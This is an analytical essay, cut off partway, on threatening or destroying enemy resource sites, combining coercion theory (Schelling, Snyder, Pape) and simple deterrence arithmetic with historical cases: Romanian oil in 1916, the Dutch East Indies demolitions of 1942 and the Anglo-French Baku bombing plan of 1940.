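# Threatening to Destroy an Adversary's Critical Resource Sites When They Cannot Be Captured

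## What it means to threaten a site one cannot seize

A resource site is a fixed installation that a state's war effort or economy depends on and that takes a long time to replace, such as an oil field, refinery, reactor, chip factory or data center. Armies have fought to capture such sites, and governments that could not capture or hold them have sometimes planned to destroy them instead. Some governments have also tried to influence a rival by threatening to destroy a site if the rival takes a particular step. The cases range from Romanian oil in 1916 to data centers in the Gulf in 2026. They fall under the study of coercion, which scholars developed largely in the 1950s and 1960s with nuclear weapons in mind, and most of the vocabulary below comes from that period.

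A state that cannot capture a rival's site may still be able to destroy it with bombs, agents or hackers. It can leave the site alone, destroy it without warning, or threaten to destroy it unless the rival complies with its demands. The American economist Thomas Schelling described the same position on a larger scale in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). He wrote that nobody believed the Soviet Union could take Hawaii or Chicago, but nobody doubted that it might destroy people and buildings there. He distinguished brute force, which takes or holds a thing whatever the opponent wants, from the power to hurt, which works only if the opponent wants to avoid the damage. Unlike brute force, the power to hurt works best while the state holds it in reserve.

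Threats to destroy a site differ depending on who holds it. In a demolition threat, the holder or its ally threatens to destroy a site that an invader might take, for example by setting oil wells on fire if the invader crosses the border. In a strike threat, an outsider threatens a site that its rival already holds and that it cannot seize. Demolishers usually have access to the site, and they know how it works, but an invader has some reason to doubt that they would destroy their own or a friend's property. A striker would lose no property of its own, but it has to find the site, get through to it, and live with the retaliation.

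### Deterring and compelling

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act by threatening a consequence. English had no settled word for persuading a rival to do something, or to stop doing it, so Schelling proposed "compellence" in *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of the same book. The two differ in who has to move first. A deterrer sets up the threat and waits, ideally indefinitely, while the rival decides whether to cross the red line, the act that the threatener says will trigger the destruction. A compeller has to act first and set a deadline that gives the rival enough time to comply, but not so much that it can ignore the demand.

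Demolition threats fit easily within deterrence. The defender has already placed the charges and made the frontier the red line, so the invader decides whether the charges go off. Schelling illustrated deterrence with a trip-wire that blows up both parties when one of them advances, and a mined oil field is close to a literal example.

Strike threats are harder to classify as deterrence or compellence. Demanding that an adversary not build a site is deterrence. Once the site is built, the demand becomes to stop running it or to dismantle it, and Schelling noted that a threat against something the opponent is already doing has some of the character of compellence. Outsiders often learn of a project only after it has begun, so a government that believes it is deterring an adversary may well be trying to compel it.

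That matters because compelling seems to be harder than deterring. Pape (1996), in *Bombing to Win*, a study of coercive air power, uses "coercion" for Schelling's compellence and gives two reasons for the difficulty. The target usually values what it would have to give up more than the coercer values getting it, and the coercer bears responsibility for striking first. He cites a count by Walter Petersen in which 24 percent of compellent threats succeeded, against 63 percent of deterrent ones. The gap vanished once Petersen controlled for the losses each side expected from a war, and Pape thinks the two samples were not comparable. The figures are therefore weak support for the conclusion, which rests mostly on the two reasons.

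### Two meanings of denial

The political scientist Glenn Snyder brought deterrence and defense into a single framework, for which the usual reference is his *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). The lecture text Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) credits him with the distinction between deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial. A state deters by punishment when it threatens losses unrelated to whether the rival attains its aim. It deters by denial when it makes the aim itself look unattainable. Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* reproduces Snyder's comparison, in which an aggressor will generally think punishment less likely than denial, but more damaging if it comes and harder to estimate in advance. Snyder also conceded that no absolutely sharp line separates the two.

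Resource denial is the military practice of destroying or disabling a resource so that the enemy cannot use it. Unlike a threat, it works even if the enemy doesn't know about it beforehand. An officer who blows up a refinery an hour before the enemy arrives, having told no one of the plan, has denied the enemy the refinery without deterring anyone. Soldiers may even prefer to act without making threats. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, observes that officers dislike the idea that they are in the business of threatening people, and that few of them see killing and dying as a form of communication.

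Deterrence by denial ordinarily means defending the point of attack. The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015) describes it as enough lethal force in or near the likely place of aggression to show that victory would be impossible or very difficult. Explosives in a refinery do not stop an army, so they deter by denial only if the army's aim is to capture the refinery. If its aim is to take the capital, destroying the refinery removes only a side benefit.

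A threat to strike a site can work by denial or by punishment. Bombing a reactor to prevent a rival from building a weapon is denial. Bombing a refinery to make a government regret a dispute elsewhere is punishment, unless the army in that dispute runs on the fuel. Pape's evidence suggests that the distinction matters a great deal. He tested his theory on thirty-three strategic air campaigns and concluded that punishing civilians with conventional bombs rarely produced concessions, while convincing a government that its military strategy would fail sometimes did. (His "denial" is broader than Snyder's, since it covers forcing a state to stop an attack or give up ground as well as discouraging an attack in advance.) On this view, losing a site influences a rival mainly to the extent that the rival's plan depends on that site. But Pape studied wartime bombing campaigns, mostly over territory,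 and his findings may not apply to a peacetime threat against a single installation. War on the Rocks, a magazine on defense policy, also reports that critics often found his categories too mechanistic.

### The arithmetic of a demolition threat

Simple arithmetic helps show where such threats fail. The numbers below are illustrative, in arbitrary units, and are not measurements of any real site.

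Let G stand for what an invader gains apart from the site, such as territory or the removal of an enemy. Let S be the value of the site intact, C the cost of invading, and p the probability, in the invader's own estimate, that the defender will destroy the site before the invader can use it. Invasion pays while

G + (1 − p)S > C

Suppose an invader would gain S = 5 from capturing the site intact and G = 6 from the rest of the invasion, with losses of C = 8. If it expects no demolition, its gain of 11 exceeds its losses, so it invades. If it believes the probability of demolition, p, is 0.8, the site adds only 1 to its expected gain. The total is then 7, which is less than its losses, so it has no reason to invade. The two sides are equal at p = 0.6.

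If G rises to 9, the invader gains 9 and loses 8 by invading, even if it is certain that the site will be destroyed. A demolition threat therefore cannot deter it unless the demolition also hurts the invader in some way beyond the lost prize.

A demolition threat can therefore deter an invasion only when C lies between G and G + S. If C is less than G, the invader will attack despite the threat. If C is greater than G + S, the invader won't attack even without it. The threat's effect thus depends on what the invader wants, so the dispute over whether China wants Taiwan for its chips bears directly on whether threatening to destroy the chip factories could deter an invasion.

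### The arithmetic of a strike threat

With a strike threat there are two calculations, because the outsider has to decide whether to go through with it.

Start with the rival. Its project is worth V if it succeeds, and abstaining from the project is worth A. The site itself, if destroyed, is a further loss of R. The strike comes with probability p and, if it comes, works with probability q. The chance that a strike both comes and works is pq, and in that event the rival is left with −R. Otherwise it has V. Its expected result is (1 − pq)V − pqR, which simplifies, and the rival proceeds while

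V − pq(V + R) > A

With V = 10, A = 4, R = 2 and q = 0.7, the left side is 10 − 8.4p. This falls below 4 only when p exceeds about 0.71, so the rival will give up the project only if it thinks a strike is quite likely.

Next, the threatener. Let B be the benefit to it of stopping the project and K the cost of the retaliation that would follow. It carries out the threat only if

qB > K

With B = 12 and K = 9, the expected benefit is 0.7 × 12 = 8.4, which is less than 9, so the threatener would not strike. A rival that can do the same sum will put p near zero, well below 0.71, and keep building. The threatened damage is large enough, but the threatener would be worse off for inflicting it. Both tests, sufficient damage and a net gain from striking, apply to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's 2025 proposal that states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

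Threatening V is deterrence by denial, because the rival would lose the aim itself, and threatening R is deterrence by punishment. If the threatened site had no part in the project, the rival would risk only R. Even if a strike were certain, the rival could then expect 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 8.6, far more than the 4 it gets by abstaining. The site would have to be worth more than four times as much for the threat to deter the rival. This fits Pape's finding about punishment, though it is only arithmetic.

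Yamashita cites a similar formula by Alexander George, a scholar of coercive diplomacy, in which deterrence is likely to hold when the probability of retaliation, multiplied by the aggressor's costs and damage, exceeds the probability of escaping retaliation, multiplied by the gain. Pape compares the benefits of resisting, multiplied by the probability of gaining them, with the costs of resisting, multiplied by the probability of suffering them. The version here adds the chance that a strike fails, the value of abstaining, and the threatener's own calculation. It omits many factors, including attitudes toward risk and effects on third parties.

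A threat can be credible even when carrying it out would be a net loss. Schelling's main advice was to get into a position where one cannot help reacting, or where failing to react would be too damaging. If backing down would mean a loss of 1 in reputation, then striking, at a net loss of 0.6, becomes the better choice. He also accepted that a leader whom others think impulsive may deter them somewhat, but doubted that a government obliged to look responsible could keep up that impression.

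### Six questions for any such threat

Each letter in the three inequalities stands for something that governments argued over, guessed at or got wrong. Six questions cover most of these problems.

The threatener's ability to destroy the site determines q, which affects both whether a strike is worthwhile and whether the threat deters the rival. Raising q from 0.7 to 0.8 in the example increases the threatener's expected benefit to 9.6, enough to justify striking, and lowers the belief needed to deter the rival to about 0.63. If q is 0.5 or less, even certainty that the threatener would strike would not deter the rival. Pape points out that a strategy that depends on surprise has no coercive value, because the coercer cannot threaten the target with it. A saboteur's access to a facility may last only until the owner learns of it, so a state that reveals this access to raise p may lower q.

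A threat is credible to the degree that the rival believes the threatener can and will carry it out once the red line is crossed. A state that strikes a site faces retaliation, while one that demolishes its own site loses something it hopes to own again after the war, and its workers may need the wages next month. But the demolisher also has a military reason to go ahead even after deterrence fails, since an intact refinery would fuel the invader's tanks. A state that threatens pure punishment has no such reason once the attack is under way. An ally may be more willing than the owner to destroy the site because it has less to lose.

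Schelling borrowed an illustration from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which an anarchist chemist carries explosive in his pocket and walks past the London police unharmed. The chemist explains that the explosive alone would not protect him, and that he is safe because the police believe he would set it off. A state that threatens to burn its own oil fields depends on the same sort of belief, and an invader may reasonably doubt that the state's engineers are as resolute as the chemist.

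A striker has to locate the site, understand what it contributes and be sure there is no duplicate elsewhere. If there is a hidden second plant, the true q is much smaller than planned. The striker also has to know, in Schelling's phrase, "what an adversary treasures". A defender who thinks the invader mainly wants S, when it mainly wants G, will threaten the wrong thing. The rival also has to know what is forbidden. Even if the charges are ready, a government that keeps its demolition plan secret leaves the invader to guess p.

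A defender that demolishes its own site too soon loses fuel or income over an invasion that might have stopped, but if it waits too long, the enemy's advance guard cuts the fuses. A striker has to act after it detects the project and before the project is finished, dispersed or buried. A compellent threat needs a deadline that the rival can physically meet. Schelling's example was that the United States could not usefully threaten to bomb Cuba next Thursday unless the Russians were out by next month.

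Deterrence also depends on assurance, the promise to spare the site if the rival complies. Schelling wrote that "One more step and I shoot" works as a threat only with the unspoken addition that the person who stops will live. If the rival suspects that the strike will come regardless, or that another demand will follow the first, then A, the value of abstaining, falls. Lowering A from 4 to 2 raises the belief needed to deter from 0.71 to about 0.95. A rival convinced that an attack is coming anyway has good reason to hurry. Demolishers' assurances are easier to believe because they want to keep the site, so an invader who stays on its own side of the border can be fairly sure they will leave it standing.

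How soon a destroyed site's output returns depends on reconstitution, which means restoring lost output by repair, replacement, dispersal to other places or substitution. Schelling remarked in the preface to *Arms and Influence*, reprinted in Isegoria's *The power to hurt is a kind of bargaining power* (2026), that a house that takes several man-years to build can burn in an hour. Destruction is much faster than building, but a determined state may still rebuild faster than its enemy expects.

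Suppose repairs recover half of what the site was worth. In the demolition example, with G back at 6, an invader certain of the explosion now expects to gain 6 + 2.5 = 8.5 and lose 8, so it invades. In the strike example, with half of both V and R recovered, a rival certain of a strike expects 5.8, which is still better than 4, so it builds. If a half-stopped project is worth half as much to the threatener, its benefit shrinks from 12 to 6, and it has even less reason to strike. Of the six, reconstitution is probably the easiest to overlook, because repairs, unlike the explosion, usually go unreported.

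### Why destroying the site uses up the threat

A threat to a site gives the rival something to protect. Once the site is destroyed, that reason to comply is gone, and the threatener can no longer offer to spare it. Schelling illustrated this with someone who threatens to throw a large bomb unless another person moves. Nobody believes the threat until the bomb has been thrown, and by then the damage is done. Pape warns the coercer against "kill[ing] the hostage", by which he means destroying everything the target values and so losing the means to threaten more.

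Once the site is demolished, the defender has almost no leverage left over the invader. The invader has already taken the losses of invading and already lost the site's value (S), so the ruined site gives it no reason to leave. It will stay if its other gains (G) are worth having. The demolition may still work as resource denial by depriving the invader's army of fuel.

A striker with many targets can destroy one and still threaten the rest. Schelling observed that states often communicate the power to hurt by some performance of it, and one burning refinery can raise the rival's estimate of p for all the others. A rebuilt site can also be threatened again. Pape calls the slow destruction of one site after another a risk strategy. He is scornful of it in conventional war, where he regards it as a diluted form of punishment and expects it to fail. His objection has force, because conventional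 bombs do limited harm to begin with and gradual destruction gives a government time to move machinery and stock fuel.

A striker considering only one site has no such choice. If it strikes, it can gain only from the destruction itself and from how long the damage lasts, because it can no longer bargain over the site.

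## Oil fields destroyed ahead of an invader: Romania in 1916 and the Dutch East Indies in 1942

Romania joined the Allies in the First World War in August 1916, and by late November German armies were closing on its oil fields around Ploiești, north of Bucharest. Britain sent Colonel John Norton-Griffiths, an engineering contractor and member of Parliament, to destroy the wells, refineries and stocks before the Germans arrived. The Romanian government reluctantly consented. According to Europe Centenary, a website on the war, the refineries at Moreni burned on 28 November. The fire at the Steaua Română refinery in Câmpina started on 5 December, almost as German troops entered the town, and the destruction of thirteen refineries around Ploiești began that day and the next. Norton-Griffiths reported destroying 398,500 tons of oil at Ploiești alone, almost half of his total.

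Counts of the damage in Romania differ. GEO ExPro's *The Winning of Romanian Oil* gives more than 1,500 plugged wells and 70 wrecked refineries. Another tally lists 1,677 wells, 1,047 of them producing, and only 26 refineries. The higher refinery count may include small distilleries.

*The destruction of the Romanian oil wells in 1916* (2009), a blog post, reports that the Germans could not restart production until spring and that output in 1917 was a third of the 1916 level. GEO ExPro reports a fall of three quarters, possibly measured from a prewar year. A second post on the same blog, *Romanian Oil Industry 1911 1916* (2012), gives 1917 output as 3,721,000 barrels and adds that Steaua Română's geologists and engineers, who knew the fields well, helped the Germans use them. The German general Erich Ludendorff called the demolition "very thorough", but it still left the occupier with perhaps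 a quarter to a third of earlier output in the first year.

Norton-Griffiths's mission was to deny Romania's oil to the Germans. They were already advancing when he began, and there is no sign that Britain or Romania had tried to deter them by threatening to burn the fields. The Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, are a better test of a demolition threat, because Japan invaded them chiefly for their oil and had good reason to expect that the Dutch would destroy it.

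### Japan's choice after the embargo

Japan produced only about a tenth of the oil it needed. In 1939, 53 percent of its oil imports came from the United States and 38 percent from the Indies, according to De Vries's *The Battle for Oil in the Dutch East Indies*, an archival study of the Palembang refineries.

In the summer of 1941, Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. *Oil & War* (Goralski and Freeburg, 1987) describes the result as an embargo in practice, though the government never clearly declared one. Japan could still apply for licenses to buy American oil, but officials approved none. Britain and the Dutch government in exile in London took similar measures.

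The Dutch weakened any threat to destroy their oil wells by joining the embargo against Japan. Japan could easily believe that the Dutch would spare the wells if it did not invade, but intact wells were useless to Japan while the Dutch refused to sell it oil.

Goralski and Freeburg put Japan's oil stocks at 70 million barrels at the start of 1941 and about 50 million in September. At a reduced consumption of 75,000 barrels a day, that would last about 22 months, and less once the fighting started. A War Ministry study early that year had compared going to war with staying at peace under a complete trade cutoff. It predicted acute fuel shortages by the third year of a war, but concluded that Japan would still be better off fighting, because the cutoff would be fatal.

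Teiichi Suzuki, president of the Planning Board, was gloomier. In *Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference* (1941), his statement for the early September conference before the emperor, he predicted that the liquid fuel reserve would run out by the following June or July, however strictly the government rationed civilians. This is hard to reconcile with 22 months' supply unless he assumed much heavier military use or counted only some fuels.

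Suzuki also estimated that if Japan secured the strategic points in the south within three or four months, it could obtain some petroleum and other materials after about six months and make full use of them after two years. He gave no tonnage and did not mention demolition. He expected a shortage of shipping, so wrecked oil fields cannot explain the whole two years. But someone who expected to capture working wells and refineries would not have allowed that long, so he probably took damage into account.

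On these figures, the case for war did not depend on capturing the fields intact. Japan could go to war and wait up to two years for the full benefit of Indies oil, or stay at peace and have almost none. The demolition inequality assumes that an invader loses nothing by staying at home, but Japan's leaders thought staying at home would ruin their country. Admiral Osami Nagano, chief of the Naval General Staff, told the emperor that without war the nation's fate was sealed.

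The order of the attack also suggests that Japan wanted the refineries intact, but not enough to risk attacking the Indies first. On 20 October 1941, the Japanese army and navy high commands considered striking the Indies directly. According to Goralski and Freeburg, a surprise attack in December offered the best chance of getting oil immediately, but it would have left strong British and American bases along the route south. The commanders chose to take Malaya and the Philippines first, which gave the Dutch two more months to prepare.

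### What the Dutch prepared and what Japan knew

At a White House meeting in July 1940, a year before the embargo, Under Secretary of State Sumner Welles objected that cutting off Japan's oil would lead it to attack Britain. Secretary of War Henry Stimson doubted this, and the discussion turned to whether the Indies wells could be put out of commission so that Japan would have nothing to gain from such a war. The idea was a form of deterrence by denial. By Stimson's account, the discussion ended without a decision.

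By October, the Indies government had given the demolition orders. Henry Eccles, an American naval officer, interviewed the American consul general in Batavia (now Jakarta), the colonial capital, and reported in *Trip from Washington to Manila* (1940) that if hostilities came, the wells and refineries were to be "totally destroyed -- not put out of commission". He estimated that this could mean losing about $300 million of American property.

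A subsidiary of the American company Standard-Vacuum had about 500 wells around Pendopo, west of Palembang on Sumatra. It had already cemented up some of the least productive and was preparing to seal others. Because the equipment was bulky, sealing them all would take several weeks of intensive work, and anyone who wanted the oil would then have to redrill. Eccles noted that the government might also force through harsher measures that could damage the field permanently.

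According to de Vries, the Dutch authorities in Batavia boasted of holding 500,000 tons of oil at Palembang and said that if a Japanese force came up the Moesi river, they would release 10,000 tons a day into the water and burn the convoy. By saying this, they threatened the invaders' lives and also made it known that they would sacrifice their own stocks. An American reporter who visited the oil island of Tarakan before the war found soldiers on the hills watching for parachutists.

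It is unclear how much of the detailed plan Tokyo knew, but Japanese commanders clearly expected the Dutch to demolish the oil facilities. They ordered their troops to seize the main oil centers quickly and undamaged. Japan therefore found the threat credible, at least in outline, but went to war anyway and put its effort into reaching the oil centers before the Dutch could finish destroying them.

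### Tarakan and Balikpapan

Tarakan, off the northeast coast of Borneo, produced nearly a million tons a year of oil so pure that ships could burn it untreated. Dutch air patrols sighted a large Japanese convoy heading for the island in January 1942, and the garrison immediately began destroying the wells. The Japanese landed on 11 January and soon took the island. *A Grave Loss*, a United Press Association newspaper report from London later that month, relayed the Dutch claim that the defenders held on until they had completely destroyed the wells and military installations. The Dutch made this claim within days of their defeat, when none of their officials could inspect the field.

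Balikpapan, farther south, had a large refinery as well as access to wells, and its garrison had more time to prepare. WW2DB, an online database of the war, dates the start of demolition to 18 January, several days before the Japanese landed. The local commander, Lieutenant Colonel van den Hoogenband, had prepared inland camps for about 3,000 people and food depots along the rivers because he meant to keep fighting with a guerrilla force. He moved the civilians out shortly after Tarakan fell.

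To save the oil facilities at Balikpapan, the Japanese sent captured Dutch officers there from Tarakan with a warning that Japanese forces would kill those responsible if the Dutch destroyed the facilities. Earlier threats had been between governments, but this one was directed at the people who would have to carry out the demolition and who could expect to be prisoners within days.

Threatening the engineers with execution was sensible coercion. An engineer may be less willing to face execution than a government is to lose a refinery, so the threat might make demolition less likely even when the government stands firm. But the message seems to have arrived around 20 January, after the work had begun, and could have saved only what was left. The demolition parties could also retreat to the camps inland, and Van den Hoogenband carried on with the work.

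After taking Balikpapan, the Japanese killed about eighty people there, most of them Dutch, in reprisal. The killings could not restore what had been destroyed. They might have frightened demolition parties at other fields, but they appear to have taken place later in February, when Japan already held Palembang, the largest prize.

### Palembang

Two refineries stood on opposite banks of a tributary of the Moesi near Palembang. Shell's subsidiary, the Bataafsche Petroleum Maatschappij (BPM), ran the one at Pladjoe, which de Vries says processed half the colony's oil. Standard-Vacuum's subsidiary ran Soengei Gerong. *Requirements for Air Ascendancy*, an American air plan from later in 1942, put Palembang at 37.8 percent of the refining capacity then available to Japan.

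A convoy on the river would have given the Dutch hours of warning, so on 14 February Japan dropped paratroops first to forestall demolition. Some flew in captured Lockheed Hudsons, a type the defenders also used. Smoke from oil tanks that the British had set alight at Singapore drifted south over Sumatra and, according to Goralski and Freeburg, helped to hide the aircraft.

Accounts differ on which unit made the drop and how many men took part. Goralski and Freeburg say a naval landing unit dropped 260 men near the airfield and 100 at the refineries on the first day. Salecker, writing on the Warfare History Network, says the army's 2nd Raiding Regiment carried out the operation with about 450 men. De Vries also names a raiding unit but puts the number at almost 600. The unit probably belonged to the army, and some of the difference in numbers may come from reinforcements who landed the next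 day.

The Dutch commander, Lieutenant Colonel L.N.W. Vogelesang, wanted to wait as long as possible before destroying the refineries. The 1940 orders had called for total destruction, but by 1942, under the influence of the oil companies, the plan for Palembang was a limited demolition that would leave the main installation intact. In the middle of the night of 15 February, Vogelesang received an order from Batavia to destroy the refineries after all. His men rushed the demolition at Pladjoe and withdrew, leaving the refinery and its huge storage tanks almost untouched. De Vries says that the Japanese put out the fires, shut the valves and disarmed most of the charges.

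At Soengei Gerong, Dutch troops held off the paratroopers long enough to set delayed charges and destroyed about 80 percent of the refinery, including the tanks.

According to Goralski and Freeburg, the paratroopers took Pladjoe almost without a fight that morning, but British and Dutch reinforcements fought their way back in during the afternoon, killing about half of the Japanese force. If so, the defenders had a second chance to wreck the plant after the enemy's intentions were clear, and still did not do it. Vogelesang's reluctance and the limited plan probably explain more of the failure than the surprise does.

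### When to give the order

Demolishing at the first alarm would have deprived the Allies of the aviation fuel they were still drawing from Palembang, and the colony of an industry that had supplied almost a quarter of its exports by value in 1938. But sealing wells takes time. If the "several weeks" for the 500 wells at Pendopo meant three, the crews could seal about 24 a day, and two days' warning would leave roughly nine wells in ten untouched. The company started with the least productive wells, which was a reasonable compromise but made the best wells the most likely to survive.

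A simple rule shows why different people choose different moments. Let h be the chance that the invader arrives before the demolition crews could finish if they started any later. Let D be the benefit of denying the site to the invader, and L the loss from destroying it when no invasion comes. Starting now makes sense if

hD > (1 − h)L

which is the same as h > L/(D + L). Again the numbers are only illustrative. For an ally that badly wants the enemy kept short of fuel and owns none of the property, D might be 6 and L might be 2, so it would start once h passed 0.25. For an oil company, D might be 1 and L might be 6, and it would wait until h reached about 0.86. The company may wait longer still, because it hopes to get the refinery back after the war and so loses from demolition even if the invader does come. BPM did recover Pladjoe, in 1946.

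It matters a good deal who can give the order. In Romania, the British were eager and supplied the men, but they needed the government's consent. Preparations at Ploiești began with General Alexandru Averescu's permission on 3 December, two days before the burning started. At Palembang, the owners had already narrowed the plan, and the local commander preferred to wait. The central government in Batavia had the final word, and the order arrived after the paratroops did.

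An officer on the spot can react faster than a government in a distant capital, but giving him the authority to order demolition raises the risk that he burns a refinery over a false report. Keeping the authority in the capital avoids that risk, but the order may then arrive too late. The choice is harder when demolition also serves as a deterrent threat. Demolishing early removes the threat while the invader might still be dissuaded, but visible reluctance to demolish encourages the invader to try a surprise landing.

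### How soon the oil returned

According to de Vries, Japanese drilling crews and engineers repaired the refineries easily and had Palembang producing again after six months. Goralski and Freeburg agree that the damage looked extensive at first but turned out to be much lighter, and that the pipelines were unaffected. Six months was also when Suzuki had expected the first southern supplies.

The owners had not expected much delay either. An Allied assessment from early 1942 reported Royal Dutch Shell's view that Japan could get crude production slightly above the prewar rate by the end of July, though it called this a very considerable engineering feat. The Allied analysts thought repairing refineries would take considerably longer than drilling new wells, and doubted that Japan could stop drawing on its reserves before the second half of 1943. The failure at Pladjoe therefore mattered more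 than one would think from the number of wells lost elsewhere.

Production figures for the war years are uncertain. According to a later Allied estimate, whose compilers admitted to having very little definite intelligence, Japan secured only about 11 million barrels of Indies crude in 1942 and would have about 55 million available in 1943. Goralski and Freeburg put prewar output at 170,000 barrels a day, or about 62 million a year. On those numbers, Japan got less than a fifth of prewar output in 1942 and could expect nearly nine tenths in 1943. If the 1943 forecast was roughly right, the fields recovered at least as fast as Suzuki had assumed when he argued that Japan must not wait.

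Output fell later in the occupation. The Japanese forced about 150 oil employees to work for them for almost a year and then sent them to prison camps. After that they had only local workers, who according to de Vries were hardly capable of maintaining the modern machinery. He cites Royal Dutch's annual reports for a drastic fall in production, which he attributes to poor maintenance and lack of investment. Even so, the two Palembang refineries were still supplying half of Japan's oil and three quarters of its aviation fuel when British aircraft attacked them in January 1945. By then the Allies were also sinking the tankers that carried the oil to Japan, a danger the War Ministry's planners had pointed out before the war.

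## Bombing oil plants beyond reach: the Baku plan of 1940 and Germany's fuel, 1943 to 1945

At Palembang, the Dutch had engineers and explosives inside the refineries, and one of the two plants still survived almost untouched. A state that can reach a refinery only by air has neither in place. In the spring of 1940, British and French planners nevertheless expected a few squadrons of bombers to wreck most of the Soviet Union's refining capacity, but they never tried it. From 1943 to 1945, British and American air forces bombed the plants that made Germany's fuel, a campaign that took far longer and far more bombs than the planners of 1940 had allowed for. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) describes what it achieved.

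### The plan to bomb Baku

When the Second World War began in September 1939, the Soviet Union was formally neutral, but it had just signed a non-aggression pact with Germany and was trading with it. Britain and France feared that Soviet oil would help keep the German armed forces running. Late that year, the Red Army invaded Finland. *That Time Britain and France Almost Bombed the Soviet Union* (Osborn, 2015) reports that the Finnish commander-in-chief, Gustav Mannerheim, asked the Allies to bomb the oilfields of the Soviet Caucasus. The French government was eager to avoid fighting Hitler and proposed fighting Stalin instead. The British part of the resulting plan was code-named Operation Pike.

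In March 1940, the heads of Britain's armed services sent the War Cabinet a Chiefs of Staff Committee report, *Military Implications of Hostilities with Russia in 1940* (1940). It placed 80 percent of Soviet oil production and 90 percent of refining capacity in the Caucasus. The army depended on this oil, as did the farms, which no longer had enough horses to do without tractors. The chiefs had been advised that a large interruption would in time paralyze the Soviet military and disorganize the country's life. The most vulnerable targets were the refineries at Baku, Grozny and Batum, with Baku by far the most important.

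The case for hurting Germany this way was much weaker. The same paper forecast that Soviet economic help to Germany would be small in 1940, because Soviet output barely met the country's own needs and its railways were already at capacity. Allied intelligence concluded that Soviet oil supplied only a small part of Germany's fuel, according to The National Interest's *Operation Pike*, which draws on Osborn's book about the plan. Much of the rest came from Romania. The chiefs did think the plan could affect Germany indirectly, because a Soviet Union short of oil would have to buy it abroad and might then come into conflict with Germany over Romanian supplies.

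The Chiefs of Staff Committee estimated that at least three bomber squadrons, operating over several weeks, might destroy the principal refineries. Its advisers thought an effectively destroyed refinery would take at least nine months to repair. By April, the plan had grown to 48 British Blenheim bombers in four squadrons and 89 French bombers, which were to drop about 1,000 tons of bombs over three months.

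The chiefs admitted some doubt about destroying all the refineries, since no air force had yet kept up an attack against defenses on that scale. They also supposed that the Soviet defenses, "being Russian", were less formidable than their numbers suggested. British raids on Germany soon gave more cause for doubt. In mid-May 1940, the Royal Air Force (RAF) sent 96 bombers against power stations and refineries in the Ruhr, and only 24 found the target area. Most of the flying against Baku was to be in daylight, and the United States Strategic Bombing Survey records that the RAF gave up daylight raids on German industry because its losses were unbearable. The Survey also records that the RAF then gave up night raids on oil and aircraft plants because crews could not find them often enough.

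The attack would also have strained Britain's forces and exposed it to retaliation. The Blenheims had to come from Britain, and sending them, together with another operation then in preparation, would have tied up nearly all the medium bombers that Britain was keeping to support its forces in France. The aircraft could reach the Caucasus only with help from Turkey or Iran, or by violating the airspace of one of them. Soviet bombers could retaliate against Abadan, where Britain had a large refinery and no air defenses, and Germany might send aircraft to help the Soviet Union. These burdens and risks all count toward K, what the threatener gives up or risks by carrying out a strike, while the benefit B was a small reduction in Germany's fuel.

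### Reconnaissance, collapse and capture

RAF crews photographed the targets for British intelligence from a camouflaged Lockheed aircraft, flying from Habbaniya in Iraq. They spent an hour over Baku on 30 March 1940 and came under anti-aircraft fire on a flight to Batum on 5 April. Analysts concluded from the photographs that Baku and Batum were both especially vulnerable to air attack.

The Supreme War Council of British and French leaders was still discussing the offensive on 23 April. Neither government had decided to attack when Germany invaded France and the Low Countries on 10 May, and the fall of France in June ended the plan.

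German soldiers then found many of the papers on a stalled train at La Charité-sur-Loire, south of Paris. The German news agency published extracts on 4 July, claiming that Germany had saved other countries from Allied scheming, and Hitler mentioned the papers in a Reichstag speech on 19 July. The disclosure was useful propaganda for Germany. By then Britain was in no position to bomb Baku, and the disclosure gave it no leverage over Moscow.

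In the spring of 1941, as signs grew that Germany would invade the Soviet Union, Britain prepared a similar plan called Raspberry. Osborn explains that the bombers would have attacked Baku and Batum to keep the oil from Hitler if Stalin gave in to German demands or German troops tried to seize the fields. The purpose was close to that of the Romanian demolition of 1916, but the British would have acted from the air and without the owner's consent. The Soviet Union did not collapse, and Britain shelved the plan.

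### Did the plan influence Moscow?

Britain and France never threatened to bomb Baku, and made no demand that Stalin could have met to avoid an attack. The Chiefs of Staff Committee wanted to attack as early as possible once war broke out, before the Soviet Union could strengthen its defenses, and a public warning would have given it time to do so. But the Soviet government could still have found out about the plan and changed its behavior, and some evidence suggests that it knew a good deal.

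On 8 March 1940, Lavrenty Beria, the head of the Soviet secret police, informed the defense minister about the sending of Anglo-French troops to Finland and Turkey (Beria, 1940, *The message of the USSR People's Commissar of Internal Affairs L.P. Beria*). The catalogue of Russia's Presidential Library also lists his report of 31 March on strategic discussions at the Allied Supreme War Council. Between those dates, the Soviet command in the Caucasus held a map exercise in which its forces repelled an attack there and then advanced into Turkey and Iran.

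So the Soviet military prepared for an attack, but it is less clear that the threat of bombing changed Soviet policy. Moscow's peace with Finland in March 1940 is weak evidence that it did, because Moscow got the territory it had demanded, and Beria's warning beforehand was about troops, not bombers. According to Osborn, serious planning for the air attack came only after Finland had left the war.

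The Presidential Library catalogue also has the record of a conversation on 27 March in which the Soviet ambassador in London and the British foreign secretary discussed resuming trade talks and the Soviet ships that had been detained. The ships would have been reason enough to talk, though one could also read the conversation as an attempt to placate Britain. The Soviet Union went on trading with Germany, which the Allies objected to most, until Germany invaded it in June 1941.

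Osborn claims that Stalin's behavior after the war clearly shows he had not forgotten how close he came to fighting the West in 1940 and 1941. Osborn does not say which behavior he means, and by 1945 Stalin had plenty of other reasons to distrust the West. The documents support the view that Moscow knew of the danger and improved its defenses, but they do not show that it gave anything up.

### Ploiești, 1 August 1943

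Romania's oil was the obvious target for anyone trying to cut Germany's fuel supply. Ploiești, where British engineers had burned the refineries in 1916, was again supplying the German armies. A small American raid in 1942 did little damage. According to Air University's *Operation Tidal Wave Heroic but Ineffective*, it mainly led the defenders to add fighters and anti-aircraft guns and to organize teams to fight fires and deal with unexploded bombs.

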